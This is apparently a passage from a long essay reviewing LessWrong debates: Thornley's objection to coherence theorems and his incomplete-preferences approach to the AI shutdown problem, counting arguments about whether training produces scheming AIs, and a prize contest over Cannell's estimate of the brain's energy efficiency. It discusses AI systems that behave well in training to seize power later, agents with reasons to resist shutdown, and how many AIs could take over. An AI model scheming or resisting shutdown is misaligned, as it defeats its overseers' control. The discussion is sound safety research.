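Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent, and that a small bonus can reveal the difference. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to one will decide the matter. But if you can't decide between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, an extra dollar with the egg will probably not help. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and uses it to answer the argument that completeness is trivial. According to that argument, an agent offered two things has to do something,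 so it either reliably picks the one it prefers or picks at random because it is indifferent.

The agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), and has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. No utility function fits these preferences. If having no preference meant having equal utility, B would have the same utility as both A+ and A, but A+ must have higher utility than A.

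Such an agent looks exploitable because it could trade A+ for B and then B for A, losing a dollar without objecting to either trade. But its preferences don't force it to make both trades. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. By trading A+ for B, the agent turns down A+. If someone then offers it A for B, it refuses, because it prefers A+ to A. It keeps B, which it does not consider worse than anything it gave up.

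The rule does not make the agent act against its preferences, because it had no preference between A and B. Thornley also argues that this holds in general. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. It prefers Y to Z, but the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. Z is worse than Y, so it is also worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept X. The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which trades it will be offered, and that it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

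As worded, though, the rule misses a case. Suppose an agent starts with A, can trade it for B, and can then trade B for A+. If it refuses the first trade, it ends up with A when it could have had A+. Thornley uses this case against a policy John Wentworth suggested, of trading only for things one strictly prefers. But Thornley's rule does not prevent the loss either, because an agent that keeps A at the first step has not yet turned anything down. The agent can avoid the loss by comparing whole plans at the start, discarding any plan whose result is worse than another's, and sticking to one of the rest. In later comments, Thornley defends this kind of planning under the name "resolute choice".

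### Whether the title misleads

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments under Thornley's post that the theorems are real and obviously concern coherence. He compared the post to one titled "there are no voting impossibility theorems". Arrow's theorem proves that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. An author could point out that the theorem doesn't apply to some voting systems, and then accuse everyone who mentioned impossibility theorems of making an error. Habryka thought people who work on voting would be justifiably annoyed.

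Another commenter replied that the comparison partly supports Thornley. Approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, falls outside Arrow's theorem. If someone argued from the theorem that all elections must be badly defective, it would be reasonable to ask whether its assumptions hold. Habryka answered that this made the example a good one, because people can point out such gaps in the voting theorems without denying that the theorems exist.

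A commenter on the EA Forum supplied a small theorem of the missing kind. Suppose an agent puts a price on every switch from one state of the world to another, and no round trip can extract money from it. If it would pay to go from state 1 to state 2, and from 2 to 3, then it would not go from 3 back to 1 unless someone paid it. Otherwise the three switches would form a money pump, which is the whole proof. Thornley accepted the theorem but noted that it only rules out cycles, which is much less than requiring the agent to maximize expected utility. The commenter agreed that no coherence theorem exists in Thornley's sense, but thought the definition strange, because people always leave out some assumptions when they put mathematics into English.

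Habryka also doubted that anyone held the view under attack, since a powerful AI could obviously violate the axioms in some trivial case that never comes up. Thornley apologised for not having been clearer. His target was a weaker claim, that every agent which does not maximise expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. Yudkowsky makes a claim of this kind in his essay, writing that if behaviour does not fit the expected utility pattern, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot". The critics fairly objected to the title, which most people would take to deny the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. But Thornley was right that the premise, as essays had stated it, leaves out an assumption that the conclusion needs.

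Yudkowsky tried to supply the assumption instead. He proposed swapping incomparable goods in whichever direction completed a money pump, since the agent would have no reason to object, and combining this with the complete class theorem. Thornley answered that an agent following the rule would object. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete case of something powerful that is neither an expected utility maximiser nor dominated, and remarked that a rock also avoids exploitation because it has no preferences. Thornley pointed to the agent with A, B and a worse version of A, but the two disagreed on whether that was concrete enough.

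### A pressure towards coherence

The argument can also survive in a weaker form. Katja Grace argued this in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), two years before Thornley's post. She was answering Rohin Shah, who had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that only twitches on the ground might value exactly that series of twitches, so we can't infer anything about what an AI will do from the fact that it maximises expected utility.

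Grace replied that Shah's point concerns logical possibility, while the question is what will probably happen. An agent that wastes resources by its own standards has a reason to change, its makers have a reason to change it, and more coherent rivals may outcompete it. Grace imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. Its owner now pays $6 for less access than the original $5 bought. An observer could invent a utility function that fits these purchases, but if the program actually values money and gym access, it has a reason to stop. Grace guesses that correcting this kind of waste usually makes an agent more goal-directed, because it no longer works against itself.

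Grace's argument does not require a theorem, so Thornley's objection does not refute it. But it supports removing cycles better than it supports filling preferential gaps. Grace expects a creature that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones to settle on a single price, such as twelve. Otherwise it might buy a red ball for fifteen blue ones, sell it for ten, and lose five. But under Thornley's rule, a creature that has given up fifteen blue balls will refuse to end up with ten, so it can avoid the loss without settling on a price. Grace also admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

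### Later objections to the rule

Thornley amended the rule in response to an objection. Suppose you turn down a lottery ticket X for a better ticket Y, and Y wins nothing. Someone then offers you a slightly worse version of X. The rule forbids you to take it because you like it less than X, but refusing would be silly. Thornley agreed and limited the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing relevant in the meantime.

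Other critics argued that decision theory concerns only outward behaviour, and that an agent that remembers what it has turned down and acts accordingly will look from outside as if it had complete preferences. Thornley's counterexample is an agent that trades A for B, then B for A, and then declines to trade A for a slightly improved B. The rule allows this, since the agent never ends up with anything worse than what it gave up. An agent with complete preferences that made the first two trades would be indifferent between A and B, so it would have to accept the improved B. Still, each refusal limits what Thornley's agent may choose later, and he concedes that after a wide enough variety of choices it must act as if its preferences were complete, though this may take very long or never happen.

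Gustafsson's argument for completeness assumes that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach, a principle that the rule violates. On this view, a dollar that you can no longer get should not affect whether you now trade an album for an egg. Thornley answers that even if this is right about rationality, it doesn't follow that an advanced AI will ignore its past, especially when remembering is so easy for it. The assumption that the agent knows its future trades is harder to defend. After a commenter described a money pump against an agent without this knowledge, Thornley admitted to being less convinced that the assumption is reasonable for predicting what advanced AI will do.

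### Agents that accept shutdown

Thornley has mainly used the objection in work on designing AI that does not resist being switched off. A 2015 paper on this problem from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute failed to find a formula for such an agent. Thornley thinks it failed because its authors considered only complete preferences, believing that coherence arguments left no alternative.

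The difficulty has the same structure as the example of the egg and the album. Let A+ be a job done well, A the same job done badly, and B being shut down. A useful agent has to prefer A+ to A. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it cannot be indifferent both between B and A+ and between B and A. If it is indifferent between B and A, it prefers A+ to B and has a reason to prevent shutdown when work is going well. If it is indifferent between B and A+, it prefers B to A and has a reason to cause its own shutdown when work is going badly. An agent with a preferential gap can care about doing the job well and still have no preference about being shut down.

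In *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024), Thornley proposed training agents to have gaps in their preferences between outcomes that differ in how long the agent runs before shutdown. The agent should then be unwilling to give up anything to make an early or late shutdown more likely. Thornley argues that this is easier to learn than "don't manipulate shutdown", because what counts as manipulation depends on complicated human preferences. Thornley and several collaborators began testing the idea in a simple setting.

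The dispute therefore showed that an assumption researchers had treated as forced was optional. It did not show that training will reliably produce preferential gaps, and Thornley grants that the method depends to some extent on agents behaving well in situations unlike their training. The worry about accumulating refusals also matters more here, because an agent that has turned down A+ in favour of shutdown must, under the rule, refuse A as well. From then on, it acts as if it prefers shutdown to a badly done job.

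### Counting schemers

Another argument for AI risk borrows a principle from probability theory. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* discusses scheming, in which AI systems behave well in training in order to gain power later. A model that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals. But a very wide range of long-term goals could lead a model to scheme, because good behaviour in training would protect whichever goal it had. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

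Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. A neural network overfits when it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. There are far more ways to be wrong about new examples than to be right, so by the same reasoning nearly every network should overfit.

They worked this out for a network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from inputs to answers is 19,999 to the power of 100 million, which has about 430 million digits. A training set of 992 problems fixes only 992 of the answers. A function picked at random from those that fit the training set would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. Real networks trained on this task do generalise, but a network can also fit its training data without generalising.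 Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some networks that were nearly perfect on training data and no better than chance on new data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its answer depends on how you divide up the possibilities. If you divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

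### Functions or programs

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who has defended a counting argument, replied that the parody counts the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many different parameter settings can compute the same function. Hubinger would count programs or parameter settings instead of functions, which can reverse the result.

Suppose a learner picks at random among programs 100 bits long. A program for the true rule of addition needs 20 bits and ignores the other 80, so 2⁸⁰ programs compute that one function. A program that memorises the training answers needs 60 bits to store them and uses the other 40 to determine its answers to all other questions, so 2⁴⁰ programs memorise the answers, and each computes a different function. The memorisers outnumber the rule by about a trillion to one if you count functions, but the rule outnumbers them by the same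 factor if you count programs. A counting argument over programs can therefore predict that networks generalise, and the parody's failure does not discredit it.

Belrose thought this version was even worse because it rests on Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that weighs all possible programs and that no physical computer can carry out. Belrose saw no reason to expect its conclusions to hold for gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks. Hubinger said he used the formalism only to expose the mistake in the parody. He said counting real parameter settings would be better, but nobody yet understands them well enough to do so.

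The parody also differs from its target in whether tests expose the problem. An overfitted network gives wrong answers to new test questions, but a capable schemer gives right answers because passing serves its goals. Steven Byrnes made a related point in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, arguing that for an AI able to scheme, every goal is compatible with good performance in training. A reviewer who had given the essay a "very grudging" +9 for its point about overfitting lowered the rating to +1 after reading Byrnes's comment.

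The same reviewer still thought that counting was the wrong way to reason about training. In 2023, Langosco and colleagues described an agent that had learned to run to the right in a video game because the coin was always there. Moving the coin in only a few per cent of training episodes was enough to make the agent go after the coin. Many strange goals fitted those episodes equally well, but the agent learned the intended one. Byrnes answered that such agents were far too simple to scheme. That is a good reason not to feel reassured about capable AI by the coin experiment, but the experiment is still evidence against the general claim that training produces an arbitrary goal from all those that fit.

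### Had the defenders relied on indifference?

Carlsmith's report sets out the strict counting argument, but Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version. It holds that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid them. Carlsmith admits that this is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope argue that it still relies on the principle of indifference, only less precisely.

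In a reply, Carlsmith defended this kind of reasoning with the example of Bob, who ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If that is all you know, you should think it fairly likely that Bob ate Chinese food. You may then learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has many more cinemas than golf courses. Counting venues would have led you to the wrong guess about his leisure, but that is little evidence about which restaurant he chose. Similarly, Carlsmith would have given overfitting a substantial probability before seeing the evidence, but does not think its absence settles whether models will scheme. To argue against scheming from the absence of overfitting, a critic would have to name what training favours and show that schemers lack it. If training favours simplicity, for instance, that might help schemers,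 since they can have very simple goals.

Hubinger denied having counted functions. But in an earlier talk, Hubinger had introduced the argument by asking how many models there are of each kind, and when someone asked what "model" meant, replied that it meant either the parameter settings or the functions, since the two correspond closely. Belrose and Pope therefore read the argument fairly, at least as people had heard it. Their refutation succeeds against an equal weighting of functions, which Hubinger and Carlsmith both say they do not assume. The defenders have not yet produced a count over real parameter settings that favours schemers, and Hubinger does not claim to have a proof.

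Belrose and Pope also argued against the idea that an AI has a goal stored separately from its other behaviour. Belrose later explained that this argument was a fallback for readers who still wanted to apply the principle of indifference to goals, and that those who reject the principle can ignore it. When a commenter complained that the essay's title overstated the case, Belrose replied that "no evidence" is an acceptable way to describe a negligible amount.

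Writers still use counting arguments. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), which links to Belrose and Pope's essay, describes them as arguments that if a space has many more Xs than Ys, X is much more likely, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". Belrose and Pope think the way networks generalise is such a reason, but Byrnes thinks we can learn little from it about an AI that can recognise a test.

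## Paying readers to check a physics calculation: the brain's energy efficiency

Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on LessWrong, argues that the human brain is already close to the physical limits of efficiency, which would leave machines less room to surpass it. Few readers can check the whole essay because it draws on thermodynamics, electronics and neuroscience. In April 2023, a reader who admired the essay but could not judge it offered money to anyone who would check it.

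### Which kind of takeoff the argument threatens

Suppose the brain uses a million times more energy than physics requires. Engineers who built an AI as capable as a person, on hardware about as efficient as the brain, could then still make that hardware a million times more efficient. Cannell estimates this would take perhaps two decades at the usual pace, but an AI that designs chips might do it much faster. People in these debates call such a jump a hard takeoff, or "foom". If the brain is already near the limit, an AI that matches its efficiency has little room left to improve, and progress afterwards should be slower.

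Cannell's main opponent was Yudkowsky, who had said in late 2021 that the brain is roughly a million times less energy-efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. In an April 2023 essay against Yudkowsky's forecasts of doom, Cannell relied on *Brain Efficiency* to say that this estimate was badly wrong.

The argument works against a sudden jump from better hardware. As a commenter pointed out under the essay, an AI could still improve through better algorithms, more training or more chips. The same commenter thought new chips would take too long to matter if a hard takeoff means days, weeks or at most months. Cannell agreed that not knowing the right algorithms was the main thing holding AI back, but thought evolution had probably found efficient algorithms too, since it had done so well on the hardware.

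### The least heat that erasing a bit can produce

A bit is any physical system with two distinguishable states, such as a molecule in either the left or the right half of a box. Erasing it means putting it in a standard state, say the left half, wherever it was before. There were two possibilities and now there is one. Entropy is *k* ln *W*, where *W* is the number of equally likely arrangements and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. So the entropy of the memory falls by *k* ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least *k* ln 2, and at temperature *T* this means they receive heat of at least

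*Q* = *kT* ln 2.

You get the same answer by slowly pushing the molecule into the left half with a piston. The pressure of a one-molecule gas is *kT*/*V*, and the work of halving the volume is the integral of that pressure, which is *kT* ln 2.

Rolf Landauer of IBM proposed this principle in 1961, according to Physics World. At body temperature (310 kelvin), the Landauer limit is 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or about 0.0185 electronvolts (eV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains moving through a potential difference of one volt. Physicists first measured the heat from erasing a single bit in 2012 (Johnston 2012, *Wiping data will cost you energy*). They used a laser to hold a tiny bead in one of two wells and tracked it as it flipped between them.

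People usually explain the limit by saying that erasing a bit destroys information and the environment has to make up for it. *Deconfusing Landauer's Principle*, an explanatory post, objects that this leaves unclear what "entropy" means. If it means a count of possible states, as above, then moving a bit requires no minimum energy, because the number of possibilities stays at two. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid the limit. According to *Beyond Number of Bit Erasures*, a history of the subject, Charles Bennett began studying how to make algorithms more reversible in 1973. Nobody has yet built a practical general-purpose computer that works this way.

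### Fifty times more for a reliable bit

Cannell says that the Landauer limit, *kT* ln 2, is useless for real computers because it applies only if you accept a 50% chance of error or wait forever. The chance that heat pushes a bit into the wrong state is about e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy that separates the states. If *E* is *kT* ln 2, the formula gives exactly one half. At 0.1 eV, errors fall to a per cent or two, and at 1 eV they become extremely rare. Cannell therefore puts the energy needed for a fast, reliable erasure at about 1 eV, some 56 times the Landauer limit at room temperature.

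One of the numbers is wrong according to the formula Cannell defends. *Brain Efficiency* gives the error rate at 1 eV as one in 10²⁵ and infers that a graphics chip made of such switches would make about two errors a month. At room temperature, the formula gives about one in 10¹⁷, or roughly a hundred errors every second for the same chip. An error rate of one in 10²⁵ would take about 1.5 eV. The correction doesn't weaken the argument, because on Cannell's premises it means that reliable bits need even more energy.

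### Wires as rows of tiles

Brains and chips both consist mostly of wiring, so Cannell makes a separate estimate of the energy needed to send signals. He models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron with an energy of 1 eV. Moving a bit from one tile to the next takes from 0.1 eV for an unreliable signal to 1 eV for a reliable one. Over a millimetre, or a million tiles, this adds up to roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit, about as much as wires on real chips use. (A femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules.)

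Sending signals at 10 bits a second along the about one million kilometres of nerve fibre in the brain would take around 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the brain tolerates more errors. Cannell estimates that the synapses, the junctions between neurons, need another 0.1 to 1 watt in total. He bases this on comparing each synaptic event to an 8-bit multiplication, which takes about 100,000 charge carriers in an analog circuit. He puts the brain's total consumption at about 10 watts and so concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

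In the comments, two physicists objected to the model of the wires. One found it "so non-physical I had to look it up" and did the calculation the ordinary way. A wire and the metal around it act as a capacitor, and charging it to a voltage *V* takes ½*CV*² of energy, where *C* is the capacitance. For a typical wire at 1 volt, this gives about 70 femtojoules per millimetre. Cannell welcomed the figure because it nearly matched his own, and he thought there was essentially no chance that the two models agreed by accident.

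But the models agree at only one voltage. At a tenth of a volt, the capacitor formula gives 0.7 femtojoules, a hundredth of the energy it gives at one volt, while Cannell's essay gives about 10 femtojoules. Cannell replied that the voltage can't be arbitrarily low because the signal has to stay well above the thermal noise, which he put at about 17 millivolts. This is a fair point about very low voltages, but a tenth of a volt is still about six times the noise.

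### A prize for moving the debate forward

The objections had little effect until 26 April 2023, when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel published *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), offering the money for spot checks or in-depth reviews of Cannell's technical claims. He was puzzled that so few people had discussed an analysis that seemed so important, and said he could not assess it himself. Cannell matched the money and posted a list of his central claims for people to challenge.

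The organiser promised to judge entries not on whether they were right, but only on whether they engaged seriously with the physics and advanced the debate, and to split the money between all serious entries. People could argue about foom, but this would not count towards the prize. These rules suited a judge who could not tell which side was correct, but they also meant that an elaborate mistake could win and that the contest would end without a ruling on anything.

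The announcement drew in people who had stayed out of the discussion. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a doctorate in physics, had thought Cannell's treatment of wires was wrong when he first read it, but didn't think it mattered enough to argue about. He began his comment on the announcement by saying he expected no prize. The organiser encouraged him to share what he knew about wires anyway, and he and Cannell exchanged fifteen comments on the subject.

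### Erasing reliably for about *kT*

DaemonicSigil, a pseudonymous LessWrong member, had published a critique of Cannell's thermodynamics two days before the prize. The organiser called it a step in the right direction but thought it fell back on exotic machines that Cannell had excluded. DaemonicSigil then spent some time on the narrower question of whether reliable erasure must take 50 times as much energy as the Landauer limit.

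A bit can be modelled as a particle in one of two hollows separated by a wall. The wall needs to be about 50*kT* high, or heat will eventually knock the particle over it. One procedure that Landauer analysed erases the bit by raising the floor of one hollow until the particle spills over into the other. Half the time the particle is already in the correct hollow and doesn't need lifting, so erasure uses around 25*kT* of energy on average. DaemonicSigil's simulation of this procedure gave about 20*kT*, roughly what Cannell would expect.

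However, the wall has to be high only while you care about the bit. Suppose you lower it first, so that the particle can wander between the hollows, and then raise one floor very slowly. Raising the floor costs energy only while the particle is on it. When the floor is at height *E*, the chance of this is 1/(1 + e^(*E*/*kT*)), so the average cost of raising it as high as you like is at most

∫₀^∞ d*E* / (1 + e^(*E*/*kT*)) = *kT* ln 2.

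At the end, the particle is almost certainly on the other side. The final height of the step makes the erasure reliable, but most of the raising takes little energy because the particle is almost never on the side being raised. Cannell's figure of a 50% error comes from treating the height of the step as the energy spent.

DaemonicSigil simulated a complete version with four states in a row. The outer two store the bit and the middle two form the wall. The procedure eases the particle into the middle, recovers most of the energy used to do so, and then erases the bit as above. It used 0.81*kT* on average, against a theoretical minimum of 0.69*kT*, and failed about once in 10¹⁵ times. It was slow, taking about 1,200 times the particle's typical jumping time, compared with about 139 times for an erasure with no wall. To address this, DaemonicSigil suggested that a computer could send its unwanted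 bits to a separate part where many erasers work in parallel.

Cannell first objected that this was an average over many bits and showed nothing about erasing a particular one. DaemonicSigil replied that only the energy use was an average, and that every single erasure had the same tiny chance of failing. Cannell's stronger objection was that the machinery that raises and lowers the wall also consists of particles that need stable positions, so the missing energy might be dissipated there. DaemonicSigil answered that the machinery makes the same movements whatever the bit was, so it ends up holding no information that needs erasing. A spinning wheel with electric charges fixed around its rim could raise and lower the wall. Landauer's own procedure also moves a floor, so the objection would count equally against the result Cannell was relying on. They did not reach agreement.

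Both had cited Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing. Cannell quoted him as saying that any reliable, irreversible device has to dissipate about 1 eV per operation, whatever technology it uses. Frank later heard about the thread and commented that he had been describing conventional designs, which erase a bit by throwing away all of its signal energy. In theory, more complicated methods can get closer to *kT* ln 2, but they are generally slower, and most studies of them leave out the energy needed to run the controls. He also recommended reading the existing papers before spending a lot of time reinventing them. DaemonicSigil was therefore right about what the laws of physics permit, though Cannell's figure was reasonable for the machines people actually build.

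### A cable that beats the limit

The sharpest exchange was about wires. A commenter called spxtr, who works in nanoelectronics, argued that Cannell had mixed up two kinds of heat. Current heats a wire that has resistance, and a large steady current produces a lot of heat while carrying no information. The Landauer limit is an amount of energy per erased bit. Dividing it by a nanometre to get an energy per length would make sense only if the signal hopped from one electron to the next, using that energy at each hop. But a change in voltage spreads along the wire as an electromagnetic field, at close to the speed of light, while the electrons barely move.

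Cannell replied that he had never modelled the heat from a steady current. Chips lose energy by charging and discharging their wires, and noise affects any medium that carries a signal. He also repeatedly pointed out that his numbers were about right. Evolution and human engineering had produced systems from very different materials that used a similar amount of energy to move a bit a given distance, and he thought a hard trade-off explained this better than coincidence.

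After repeating the objection several times, spxtr gave up, called the model a crackpot theory and said that joining in had been a mistake. The organiser noted that spxtr was the second person in the thread to signal that they needed to withdraw, and reminded spxtr that winning didn't require convincing Cannell. The reminder helped, and spxtr was willing to go on discussing the physics with others.

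Ege Erdil, one of the others, also found the tiles very strange but complained that spxtr had only asserted that they were unphysical. Erdil doubted that anyone could beat Cannell's numbers by sending data down a long Ethernet cable. In response, spxtr worked out an example with a rigid coaxial cable. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces the example.

The cable is 100 metres long and loses 10.9 decibels at a frequency of 5 gigahertz. If you put in 1 watt, about 0.08 watts come out and 0.92 turn into heat. The number of bits per second that a noisy channel can carry is

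*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

a formula from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The bandwidth *B* is 5 gigahertz, the received signal *S* is 0.08 watts, and the thermal noise *N* is *kTB*, about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ watts. The capacity is therefore about 160 billion bits per second. Dividing the heat by the number of bits and the length gives 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, which is less than a hundredth of the lowest figure in Cannell's essay. (spxtr converted the decibels slightly wrongly and got 0.05.)

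Erdil found this fairly convincing and told spxtr that putting it at the top of the thread would probably have made the earlier argument unnecessary. Cannell answered that his estimate was for the tiny wires inside chips and had never been a lower bound on every way of using a wire, and that real coaxial equipment uses 1 to 5 femtojoules. According to spxtr, such figures include the electronics at both ends of the cable, and a theoretical minimum should be lower than what cheap equipment achieves. Cannell then made his own estimate for a wave in a coaxial cable, which was in the same range as spxtr's.

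### Why the wrong model gave the right number

If there are no tiles, chips must use about as much energy as the tile model predicts for some other reason. Steven Byrnes (2023) offered one in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, two months after the prize announcement. A transistor is a switch that needs around 500 millivolts to work reliably, but a signal on a wire would be well above the noise at about 0.7 millivolts. Chip designers use the same voltage for both because it is much simpler. Since energy goes up with the square of the voltage, the wires use several hundred thousand times more energy than they need to.

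With 500 millivolts and the capacitance Byrnes assumes, the loss is about 11 femtojoules per millimetre, close to the bottom of Cannell's range. Byrnes considers the agreement a coincidence, though less of one than it looks, because the relevant physical constants can be combined into an energy per length in only a limited number of ways.

He also explains that a wire on a chip does not copy its bit from tile to tile, because on a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises everywhere at practically the same time. Two neighbouring tiles never hold different values, so there are no extra possibilities to remove, and Landauer's principle requires no energy for removing them.

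Cannell's practical forecast holds up better than his physics. To lower the voltage, engineers would have to put a tiny voltage converter at every transistor or replace the transistors with something else, such as mechanical switches small enough to fit on a chip. Byrnes thinks that several of these ideas are sound and that some have worked in the laboratory, but he is "not particularly holding [his] breath" for factories to adopt them. Cannell's number may therefore be a reasonable estimate of how efficient chips will be in ten years, but an AI with much more engineering skill would not necessarily face the same barrier.

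### The awards and the changes to the essay

In July 2023, the organiser awarded $150 each to Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes. Cannell paid part of the $600 total, although the winners had argued against him. The thread had attracted more than a hundred detailed comments. The rules excluded a verdict, but the organiser gave his own opinion in the award post. He had once been sympathetic enough to Cannell's view to give a talk on it, but was now "much more skeptical". He thought the tile model was probably invalid, or at least needed to be stated much more explicitly and peer reviewed, but he still found much of the essay's discussion of hardware trade-offs sensible.

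The contest did not settle how efficient synapses are. Yudkowsky had asked in the thread how a brain could be within even three orders of magnitude of the limit when each signal across a synapse takes about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter, plus thousands of ions the cell has to pump back out. Cannell answered that a synapse does much more than pass on one bit, because it also stores a connection strength, multiplies the signal by it and updates it. He said that doing all this to several bits of precision takes many particles in any analog device. Yudkowsky replied that this did not explain why the complicated work needed 10,000-fold redundancy.

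Cannell's estimate is reasonable if a synapse has to do an 8-bit analog multiplication. But DaemonicSigil pointed out that a digital circuit needs to erase only about 16 bits to multiply two 8-bit numbers, which takes about 0.3 eV at the Landauer limit, compared with several thousand eV for the analog version. Cannell called that comparison nonsense because it ignored reliability and the wiring inside the multiplier. Another commenter made the more basic objection that Cannell had estimated the energy needed to imitate a synapse, while nobody knows how much of what a synapse does is necessary for thinking.

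Cannell conceded two points about wording. When a critic complained that he often wrote "thermodynamic limits" where he meant the limits of conventional computers, he said this was fair and that he should be more careful. He also regretted calling his wire energy "fundamental". The original phrase was "the fundamental (nano) wire energy". By December 2025 it was "the fundamental baseline irreversible (nano) wire energy", with the same numbers and no note about the change. The conclusion of that part of the essay still places the brain within about a factor of ten of "fundamental thermodynamic/energy efficiency limits given its size".

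Soon after publication, Cannell rewrote the section on circuits and clarified the introduction in response to comments, but he kept the tile model because he still believed in it. The added word "irreversible" makes the sentence easier to defend, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's objection, because his low-voltage wires would be ordinary metal ones.

### Asking physicists before publishing

Joe Carlsmith consulted about thirty experts, including several physicists, for his 2020 report on a related question, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he wrote it for, published summaries of many of the conversations, so readers can see which expert said what.

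One of Carlsmith's four methods uses the Landauer limit to set an upper bound. A brain that runs on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most 20 ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, bits per second. If each basic arithmetic operation requires at least one erasure, a computer that matches the brain should not need more operations per second than that. Physics does not guarantee this assumption, since reversible operations erase nothing, so Carlsmith asked physicists how plausible it was for a brain. One of them, Jess Riedel, said that the nerves that carry simple commands to a muscle use far more energy than the Landauer limit requires for so little information, partly because such a large and complicated system needs redundancy. Yudkowsky made a similar objection to Cannell three years later.

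In a footnote to *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell complains that Carlsmith's report contains too many poorly informed estimates, gives an unnecessarily wide range, ignores the energy of wiring and is confused about analog computation. Carlsmith's range did span several orders of magnitude. But the experts disagreed, and Cannell got his narrower range partly from the calculation that the physicists later criticized in detail.

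If Cannell had asked a physicist about the tiles before publishing, the physicist would probably have told him what the first commenters did. Cannell would have heard it in private, before he had a published model to defend, and the physicist would not have had to win an argument in front of an audience. But experts in interviews answer the questions they get and may never see the calculation that the author builds on their answers. Interviews also take a lot of time, and a grant-maker's employee can get a professor to talk more easily than a blogger can.

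### Whether the answer changes the risk

Byrnes maintained throughout that none of this mattered much for AI risk. In a comment on the prize announcement, he wrote that if an AI as capable as a person used a thousand times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost less than his local minimum wage. If a brain uses 10 watts, a thousand times that is 10 kilowatts, which costs $1.50 an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. At about a hundred thousand times the brain's consumption, electricity would cost $150 an hour, close to the pay of a skilled professional. Cannell estimated that AI on the graphics chips of the time would use about 1 kilowatt per mind, only a hundred times as much as the brain.

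Cannell largely agreed. He replied that the world generates less than 5 terawatts of electricity, so all of it could power at most 250 million AIs using 20 kilowatts each. But Byrnes thought that 5,000 would be enough to take over, given how much of the world Hitler and Stalin had each seized with one human brain. Both Cannell and Byrnes expected a shortage of chips long before a shortage of power.

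It also wouldn't help Yudkowsky's side much if Cannell were wrong by a factor of a thousand. Hardware could improve more in the long run, but somebody would still have to design and manufacture it. A takeoff within weeks would have to come mainly from software or from taking over existing machines, and the Landauer limit has little bearing on either. Another critic accepted Cannell's claims about computing hardware for the sake of argument and said they still came nowhere near showing that there would be no foom. Cannell thought the claims weakened Yudkowsky's case by showing that evolution designs well, but he did not say they proved there would be no foom. His argument goes from one kind of efficiency to another and relies on more than thermodynamics.

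Efficiency does matter for some other questions. Cannell mentioned robots, which have to carry their own power supply. A commenter on the award post hoped that if advanced AI always needed 10 kilowatts or more, individuals would at least be unable to run it secretly at home. Another pointed out that a single data-centre rack uses about that much.

This matters most for the advice at the start of *Brain Efficiency*, where Cannell argues that if brains are highly efficient, AI will have to become more like them, so people who want safe AI should drop everything and learn how brains work. One of the first comments compared this with flight. Birds fly far on each calorie, but once fuel was cheap, an airliner could cross the Atlantic faster without copying them. If electricity is as cheap for AI as Byrnes's arithmetic suggests, designers can afford to waste it too, and the advice needs support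 other than the energy calculation.

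## Testing a simplified statement against chemistry: proteins and diamond

Yudkowsky thinks biology falls far short of what physics allows in strength as well as in energy use. For about fifteen years he explained the gap in strength by saying that proteins are held together by van der Waals forces, which he likens to static cling, and not by covalent bonds. He argued that much stronger molecular machines are therefore physically possible and that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) could build them. In December 2023 titotal, the physicist who had rewritten the lesson about the mirror, collected the different versions of the statement and argued that it was false. The chemistry is in textbooks, so most of the dispute was about what Yudkowsky had meant.

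### What holds a protein together

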